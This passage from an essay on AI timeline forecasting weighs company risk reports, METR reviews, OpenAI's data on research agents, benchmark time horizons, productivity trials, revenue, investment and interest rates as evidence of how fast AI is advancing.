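Anthropic came close to that number in its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in that rating than before,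 partly because its best models had become too capable for its most useful tests.

The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa says that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either version.

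Anthropic's statement in August also used a slightly different baseline from its policy. The statement compared research with AI to what the company could have done without it, while the policy compares the current pace with the past. Suppose progress is now twice the old pace and would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI has then multiplied progress by only 1.67, yet the company has met the policy's condition on speed.

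In its separate review of the risk report, also published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In May, reviewing the previous report, METR had accepted that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other things, it complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate it completely.

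Cotra's view that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration is reasonable if METR's overall judgement is right, but the AECI figures alone don't establish it. The main estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and its interval extends well to either side. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest earlier rate, whereas METR's baseline may include an unusually slow period. The condition about AI is easier to satisfy, because AI only has to be a plausible cause. Even Tadepalli's lower estimate of 44% would probably be enough, since in his account Anthropic added the experiment compute in response to AI.

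## Records of AI agents doing research work

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, but OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use AI agents, *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a follow-up with the same main title (November 2026). The reports show agents taking over a good deal of well-defined work, but contain much less evidence on whether OpenAI's models are improving faster as a result.

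### Inputs, activity and output

Inputs are what a company puts into research, such as agent usage and spending. Activity is the work that follows, such as writing code and running experiments. Output is better models. Inputs and activity can grow much more than output, because agents may speed up a step that wasn't the main bottleneck. If a project takes four days of coding and six days of waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, agents that make the coding four times as fast shorten the project from ten days to seven, so research goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

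OpenAI's inputs have grown very quickly. Total agent runtime was below total human working time until June 2026. The later figures in this table come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Agent use in OpenAI's research organisation | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
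| Median researcher, per day | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Eight-hour agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The dollar figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Median spending quadrupled in about two months, while runtime less than doubled. OpenAI points out that spending can rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or because the models behave differently, so spending is a poor guide even to activity.

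Activity has grown less evenly. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reads OpenAI's November charts as showing that researchers' token use has risen tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor perhaps eightfold. But the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. In September, OpenAI had reported that experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but noted that its compute supply had also grown a lot.

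Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in the code each contributor merges per day. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies a labour uplift above 2. The effect on research output depends on how much of research is coding. With a Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output if code has a weight of one third, but raises it by only 23% if the weight is one tenth. Both results assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code.

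Grendel1209 thinks the flat number of experiments in OpenAI's data counts against METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too. This argument is reasonable, but the data don't rule out the speedup METR found. Agents may have made each experiment at OpenAI more informative, or compute may be limiting OpenAI more than Anthropic, which may have bought more of it for experiments.

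OpenAI also restricted some of its research over the summer for safety reasons. In one week in August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on its most capable class of models fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Total compute use therefore barely changed, and someone tracking only that figure would have missed the fall.

OpenAI's November report lists code and experiments under "outputs", along with OpenAI ECI, the company's own capability index. Only the index measures whether the models are getting better, so it is the natural figure to compare with Anthropic's AECI trend, though a faster rise would not show how much AI contributed to it.

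### How often agents finish a task

OpenAI used an AI classifier to go through the tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimate how long each would take a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For November, OpenAI updated the method and reported how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
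|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates describe tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not a random sample of research work. Tasks with an identifiable outcome are probably also easier than the rest. The classifier may be more lenient than a colleague. METR found in March that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions by recent agents that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

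The average combines kinds of work with very different results. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents failed 75% of the coding tasks. That is too harsh, because the 75% includes any tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, and an agent that needs one correction in a day's work can still save a researcher most of the day. In the six months to July, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

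Changes in what people delegate could make the trend look steeper or flatter than the improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report shows monitoring taking up a growing amount of agents' work. A shift towards tasks that agents do well would raise the average success rate even if the agents stayed the same. But people may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents. Suppose agents improve from 30% to 60% on easy three-hour tasks and from 5% to 30% on hard ones. If hard tasks stay at a fifth of the total, average success rises from 25% to 54%. If they grow to half of the total, it rises only to 45%.

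Some evidence suggests that people are delegating longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. They found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. OpenAI's time bands adjust for longer tasks but not for harder tasks of the same length. Without a fixed set of tasks, we can't tell which effect is larger.

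### An automated intern and an automated researcher

In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

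The claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. For the same reason, reaching the milestone is weak evidence about the next one. An intern can rely on someone else to choose the question and notice when the answer makes no sense. OpenAI classified its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

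The automated researcher would also work under human supervision, so it need not be a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and March 2028 is not necessarily OpenAI's date for one.

In interviews with OpenAI, its researchers complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they said that people had come up with the ideas the report sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If agents have started to contribute ideas for pretraining, that matters more for an SAR than any increase in code, but a few interviews can't show how often it happens.

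OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as productive as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The compute answer implies a labour uplift of only about 1.3 under Greenblatt's formula. The two answers correspond to research speed gains of 32% and 17%.

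These figures are far below the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's Slack polls. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap, because people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, and someone who loses frontier agents may still have older ones. But a roughly tenfold uplift would make agents worth far more than 40% of a team, so the survey is some evidence that OpenAI's uplift was much smaller than that.

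Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures how much of the work AI does, while OpenAI's 46% success rate covers only work that people have already delegated, so the two figures can't be used to judge which company's agents are better.

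Google is more cautious. Its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a model released in October, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

### Benchmark horizons and company horizons

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He estimates a model's METR time horizon from its ECI score, then compares it with the length of the tasks the model completes inside the company. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the company figures by factors of 111 and 114. Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12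 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's October success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. It assumes that METR's logistic curve also fits OpenAI's tasks and that the middle of each time band can stand for the whole band.

On METR's own tasks, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in November. The 80% horizon is typically 5.5 to 11 times shorter, so it would be about four to seven hours, or 18 to 36 times Naam's 12 minutes. A ratio of 33 is therefore plausible, but the 26.7-hour estimate seems several times too long. One objection to Naam, that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this purpose, applies mainly to the ratios of 133 and 177. At 50% success, the gap is about 18-fold. In March, Greenblatt had guessed that horizons on ordinary company work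 were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

Another objection is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of OpenAI. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Anthropic would need roughly that lead for its agents to match the benchmark-based estimate for OpenAI's. A lead of a few months is plausible, but it would close only a small part of the gap.

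A better objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. METR tries to remove faulty tasks, but a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them. Recalculating OpenAI's October horizons on the remaining tasks raises the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 4.1 hours and the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. A fifth is only an illustration, as nobody has published the true share.

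The two sets of figures may also measure different people's time. METR times contractors who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to people who already know the company's systems. In METR's original time horizon study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a small set of METR's own programming tasks. If OpenAI's estimates assume people as familiar with the work as those maintainers, a task that OpenAI puts at one hour might take five hours or more by METR's measure, which could explain much of the gap.

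Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more for forecasting than the size of the gap. If company horizons stay 33 times shorter than METR's, a milestone defined by company tasks arrives later than a naive reading of METR's chart would suggest, but the doubling time is unchanged. If the gap widens, the doubling time is longer and the delay keeps increasing. Naam bases the claim that it is widening on OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October.

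OpenAI's success rates give only partial support. The March rates imply a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, which rose to 2.2 hours over seven months. That is one doubling every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The implied 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. But calculating it means extending the curve well beyond the data, because the success rates in both time bands were below 50% in both months. If researchers delegated harder tasks over time, the agents improved faster than either figure suggests.

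Naam is therefore right that METR's horizons should not be read as hours of ordinary company work. His evidence is weaker for the claim that real capabilities are growing much more slowly than forecast. Forecasters who already expected an Automated Coder (AC) to need a METR horizon of many months or years had allowed for some of the gap, so they should change their dates less than forecasters who equated the horizons with hours of ordinary work.

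### Public contests and randomised trials

Outsiders can check some research progress without a company's permission. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. The record was 45 minutes in 2024 and fell below three minutes in 2025. Since the hardware and the target stay the same, the improvement comes from better algorithms and code, which anyone can inspect.

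In April 2026, METR classified the contributions of people and agents to the speedrun to see what can be learned from such public challenges about the acceleration of AI research. This approach measures output, so an agent gets credit only for changes that improve the result. Credit is difficult to divide when a person has an idea, an agent implements it and neither would have succeeded alone. The trend in the record is also hard to interpret, because the easiest improvements come first. A steady pace could mean that AI contributes little or that it is making up for ideas getting harder to find.

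Even a large contribution from agents to the speedrun would not mean that they could contribute as much to research at AI companies. A speedrun experiment takes minutes and produces a clear score, which suits agents well. Testing an improvement to a large model may be expensive, and some changes that help a small model stop helping at a larger scale. The speedrun is therefore better evidence about agents' ability to optimise code than about their research taste.

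Randomised trials can measure how much AI helps people without relying on their impressions. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%.

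That result is now out of date, since the developers used tools from early 2025, before agents could reliably handle long tasks. It is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. The trial also timed whole tasks, so writing more lines of code did not count as higher productivity.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because some developers would no longer take part if they might have to work without AI. In addition, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. As AI becomes more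 useful, a trial of this kind increasingly leaves out the people and tasks that benefit most.

METR's newer pilot avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. In METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng investigates another substitute, using 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to put an upper limit on the productivity gain. The estimate is only an upper limit because people also give AI tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and finishing such a task quickly doesn't save the hours it would have taken by hand.

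## Economic signals

Economic data add to tests and company records of what AI can do by showing what people will pay for it. The signals tend to move in order, starting with capital spending, because companies spend on chips and data centres before they have anything to sell. Revenue rises when customers start paying, then adoption spreads to more firms, and those firms change whom they hire. Productivity and output growth come last, because they average over the whole economy. By late 2026, capital spending and revenue had risen sharply, but AI's effect on productivity was still hard to find. Both an ordinary investment boom and the early years of an economic transformation would produce that pattern.

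### Capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the projected total for 2026 above $800 billion. It estimates that the American buildout will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or telecoms networks took.

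This spending is evidence of what well-informed companies expect, and it buys the compute that future models need. Those expectations may be wrong, as many telecoms companies' were in the late 1990s, but the chips will exist either way. Headline commitments are weaker evidence than money spent. According to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, but only $70 billion is due within 12 months.

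Chip rental prices help to show whether chips are being used, because rents would fall if new data centres stood idle. Over the past decade, the cost of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year. But Wiblin reports that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. Rents are an imperfect measure of customer demand, because AI companies also rent chips for research and pay for them partly with investors' money.

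In 2026, the five companies' capital spending is set to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so further growth in spending depends more on lenders and shareholders. If these investors lose confidence, compute will grow more slowly and milestones that depend on it will probably arrive later.

### Revenue and how companies count it

Anthropic had to publish audited accounts to sell shares, which gave forecasters much better revenue data than leaks had. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives the total for the first half of the year, and her report on the updated filing, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), adds the next three months:

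| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Growth if sustained for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 35-fold |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.7-fold |

The extrapolation that showed Anthropic's revenue exceeding world GDP in early 2028 failed within a quarter. It implied annualised revenue of about $140 billion by August, but third-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $68 billion a year.

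Revenue growth can slow even when use is growing as fast as before. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. The company was also buying extra compute at short notice for well above its long-term contract prices, so a shortage of chips may have limited sales. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before over a period that includes this slowdown, so revenue can be a poor guide to capability over a few months.

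OpenAI's revenue appears to have stopped growing in the autumn. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal expectations. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, as reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. If customers moved to Anthropic or Google, the flat revenue is evidence about OpenAI's products rather than about demand for AI.

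The two companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this difference is why OpenAI's annualized revenue has been given as both $50 billion, by its own method, and $70 billion, by Anthropic's. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so its figure also depends on the method used.

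For a forecaster, using the same method throughout matters much more than whether that method counts partner sales in full. Counting them in full multiplies OpenAI's revenue by 1.4, equivalent to less than two months of growth at tenfold a year. But anyone who compared September's widely reported $70 billion with November's $50 billion would wrongly conclude that revenue had fallen 29%, because the two figures count partner sales differently.

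In July, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. If Anthropic keeps its third-quarter growth rate and OpenAI's revenue stays flat, they will reach about $170 billion, or $190 billion with OpenAI's partner sales counted in full. Todd's test was whether Anthropic would slow to OpenAI's growth rate once it had most of the revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic's annualised growth was 4.7-fold and OpenAI's was about fivefold. This favours Todd's slower case, in which the old industry trend continues, but it is only one quarter of data, and Anthropic's share of the revenue was not much above half.

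### When the revenue trend has to bend

Suppose an AI company's revenue starts at $50 billion and grows tenfold a year. World output is about $120 trillion, which is 2,400 times as much:

log₁₀(120,000 / 50) = 3.4 years

On this trend, the company would pass today's world output in spring 2030, so its growth has to slow before then unless AI makes world output grow extremely fast. If growth slowed at 1% of world output, AI would be another very large technology industry, whereas at 10% or more it would probably be doing a large part of the world's work.

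Ordinary software companies give some idea of how growth slows. In a discussion of Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), the commenter JoshYou quotes data from the investor ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies. Each time their revenue doubles, their growth rate tends to fall by between a third and a half. Tenfold growth is a rate of 900% a year, so after one doubling it would fall to between 450% and 600%. Applying this rule to the same $50 billion gives very different dates:

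| Growth rate | Time to $1.2 trillion (1% of world output) | Time to $12 trillion (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 900% a year | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Falls by a third per doubling | 2.0 years | 5.9 years |
| Falls by half per doubling | 3.1 years | 21 years |

All three paths lead to a trillion-dollar company by about 2030, so the revenue data support that conclusion fairly well. They are much weaker evidence of when AI will make up a tenth of the economy, because that date depends mostly on how growth slows. The ICONIQ rule may not apply, because Anthropic grew by about 800% in 2025 and its growth then sped up, contrary to the rule. In the third quarter, growth slowed far more abruptly than the rule predicts.

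### Adoption, employment and productivity

A quarter of US businesses use AI, and over 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These figures count a firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot the same as one that has agents doing its accounts. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A rise in intensive use would be more informative to a forecaster than a rise in the number of users.

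Employment is harder to interpret. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

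The decline began more than two years before agents became reliable enough for programmers to hand them whole projects, so something other than AI probably started it, and AI is less likely to be the main cause. The estimate of 1.5 million assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effect as small and mixed. If the gap suddenly widened in 2026, mostly in jobs that agents can do, that would be better evidence of AI's effect than the total since 2023.

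American labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Labour productivity can rise because firms buy more equipment or work their existing staff and machines harder. Total factor productivity measures the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a version from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that also adjusts for how hard firms use their workers and equipment, and which grew by only 0.07% over the same year. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI could have caused it.

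### Why growth in output comes last

AI has already raised American output slightly, mainly because companies are building data centres. Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its old trend. About 1 percentage point of this went on imports, which do not add to American output, so the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend, brings the total to 0.6%.

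A year earlier, Furman had calculated that annualised growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Imports explain much of the difference between that result and his newer estimate, which found a much smaller effect. When a company imports $100 of chips, investment rises by $100 and net exports fall by $100, leaving GDP unchanged. Subtracting only the investment therefore overstates AI's contribution to GDP by $100. But Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, so the newer estimate could be somewhat too low.

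Neither calculation measures whether AI makes people more productive. Building a data centre adds the same amount to this year's GDP whether or not anyone ever finds a use for it. Furman sees possible signs of a productivity gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimate.

Capable AI takes time to speed up output growth because firms have to discover what it can do, reorganise work around it and find ways to check its results. Where AI speeds up only part of a job, the remaining part limits the gain. AI also starts from a tiny share of the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $120 billion a year, or 0.1% of world output. If that revenue grew tenfold a year, it would reach 1% of today's output after one year and 10% after two. Most of the effect on growth statistics would appear in the second year, so they would give very little warning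 even of a transformation.

Some milestones can be reached without any change in the wider economy. For example, one company could have an Automated Coder (AC) while every other firm carried on as before.

Rapid economic growth would be strong evidence that highly capable AI is near, but a lack of it is only weak evidence against this. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all work by 2032. She thinks the world economy has a 2% chance of growing by over 6% next year if that is true, and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Seeing such growth should raise her probability from 30% to about 90%, while not seeing it should lower her probability only to 29.6%.

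### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to check economic data for early signs that information technology is leading towards ever-faster growth. If machines can easily replace workers, productivity growth should keep rising as machines become cheaper and more plentiful. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital instead of to workers, should keep rising too.

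The capital share is informative because it depends on how easily capital can replace labour:

capital income / labour income = constant × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here K/L is the amount of capital per worker and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. A similar elasticity determines whether a shortage of compute limits AI research. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker rises tenfold. If σ is 2, capital is a good substitute for labour and its share of income rises to 68%. If σ is 0.5, its share falls to 6%, because extra machines are worth little with too few workers to run them. When σ is 2, output can eventually grow about as fast as machines can produce more machines.

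Most of Nordhaus's tests gave no sign that a singularity was near, but his data predate the current AI boom. A growth test would still fail on the latest productivity figures. The capital share can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between firms. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that Nordhaus tests one set of assumptions among many possible ones. The tests are best at detecting a transformation that has already begun to reach the whole economy, so they are poor at forecasting an AC or a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

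### What interest rates would show

Financial markets could give earlier warning, because investors trade on what they expect. Chow and colleagues argue that the most useful price is the long-term real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save. Borrowers must then offer higher rates to attract the remaining savings. The standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, is

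r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, ordinary growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, r is 3%. If growth is certain to be 30%, the level Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, r is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction is 10%, r is 13%.

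In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real interest rates tended to precede higher growth. Surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries gave similar results. But people in these countries have never expected growth of 30%, so the argument relies on the formula linking real rates to growth holding far outside the range of the data.

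Long-term real rates were low when the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a post. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low rates rule out less than this suggests, because investors can be uncertain. With the same values for ρ and γ, a bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 41 cents today if growth stays ordinary, a yield of 3%. If growth jumps to 30% after ten years, the bond is worth almost nothing today, because everyone will be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. An investor who gives the fast future a 20% chance will pay about 33 cents, which raises the yield only to 3.7%. At a 50% chance the yield is 5.3%, and at 80% it is 8.3%. Low rates are good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was likely, but they are compatible with investors giving it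 a one-in-five chance.

Economists have also questioned the formula's assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly makes existing goods cheaper, extra money will matter less to people in the future. But if it creates new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may save more now to afford them. People who fear extinction also probably don't stop saving, since the money will still be useful if they turn out to be wrong.

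People might even save to have more wealth than others when AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete in this way and accept lower returns on productive capital because wealth also has strategic value. In the model, interest rates still come under strong upward pressure well before AI arrives, but they diverge from returns on capital, so returns on machines and buildings would be a misleading substitute for interest rates.

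*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that US bond yields tended to fall around major model releases. In a simple model of interest rates, this means that investors came to expect less growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or an economy without scarcity less likely. One explanation is that investors had expected even better models.

A rise in real rates would now be harder to interpret than it would have been in 2023. Furman points out that data centre construction is adding demand to an economy already at full employment, which pushes interest rates up. Companies are also borrowing heavily to pay for the construction. Rates could rise for these reasons even if no investor expected transformative AI.

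Share prices are even more ambiguous. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing. In early November, the Nasdaq fell to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). US indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic's shares began trading later that month, yet *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a strong first day. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were 45% above their initial price, while Nvidia's fell 8% that day after the report on OpenAI's revenue and a Senate hearing with its chief executive. Investors seem to have changed their minds about which companies will profit. That doesn't necessarily mean they expect AI to improve more slowly. The fall in share prices matters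 more as a threat to funding for new compute.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Stefan Schubert considers revenue perhaps the most direct evidence that AI will make up a large share of the economy within a decade. He argues that hype is a more plausible explanation for share prices and investment than for spending by people who use AI every day. Wiblin puts Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models at over 70% by May 2026, so the company's growth is also unlikely to have come from selling below cost. Schubert accepts that the trend could break, but thinks people who expect it to slow dramatically should have to explain why.

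Yarrow Bouchard replied to Schubert that useful but narrow AI could also earn a lot of money, and that a trend needs a causal explanation before anyone extends it. This is a good objection to extrapolating revenue all the way to world output, but it is less convincing against the claim that revenue is evidence at all, because sceptics who thought AI was useless would not have predicted tens of billions of dollars in sales.

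The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) expect much less change. They were told to assume that by 2030 AI would outperform the best humans in research, coding and leadership, and would handle nearly all physical tasks. Even then, they forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, with 55% of adults still in the labour force, compared with about 61% today. Schubert suspects that they did not fully take in the scenario, and notes that few of them have studied how AI affects growth. His suspicion is plausible, since it is hard to see why so many people would still have jobs under those conditions.

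The survey's 3.5% forecast assumes rapid progress in AI and covers only what happens afterwards, so it is not evidence for long timelines, although the survey is sometimes cited that way. A forecaster could accept the 3.5% figure and still expect an SAR before 2030, as long as she did not expect it to show up in growth statistics.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will largely determine how quickly its effects appear. A hospital, for example, can buy a better model in a day but may need years to change its procedures, staff training and liability rules. Fast-growing AI revenue alongside nearly flat total factor productivity fits their view, but it also fits a transformation in its early stages.

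This argument applies much more to economy-wide milestones than to an AC. AI companies build the models, know how to use them and have strong reasons to reorganise around them, so they face fewer of these delays. But slow adoption elsewhere can still affect them. Wiblin estimates that data centres costing $600 billion a year would need about the same amount in annual revenue to earn a good return, several times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. If hospitals, banks and governments take a decade to adopt AI, investors may stop paying for new compute long before then, and progress in capabilities would slow too. Some timeline models include this feedback from the wider economy.

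## Models that start from training compute

Three well-known timeline models start by estimating how much compute training a sufficiently capable AI would take, then calculate when someone could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model gave a median of 2050 in 2020, and Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave about 2040 in 2023. If the original estimates of growth in compute and algorithms are replaced with measured growth, both models give dates around 2030. Epoch AI's GATE model extends the method to the whole economy. All three models depend on an estimate of the compute required, which nobody can check by measurement until a sufficiently capable AI has been trained.

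### Bio Anchors

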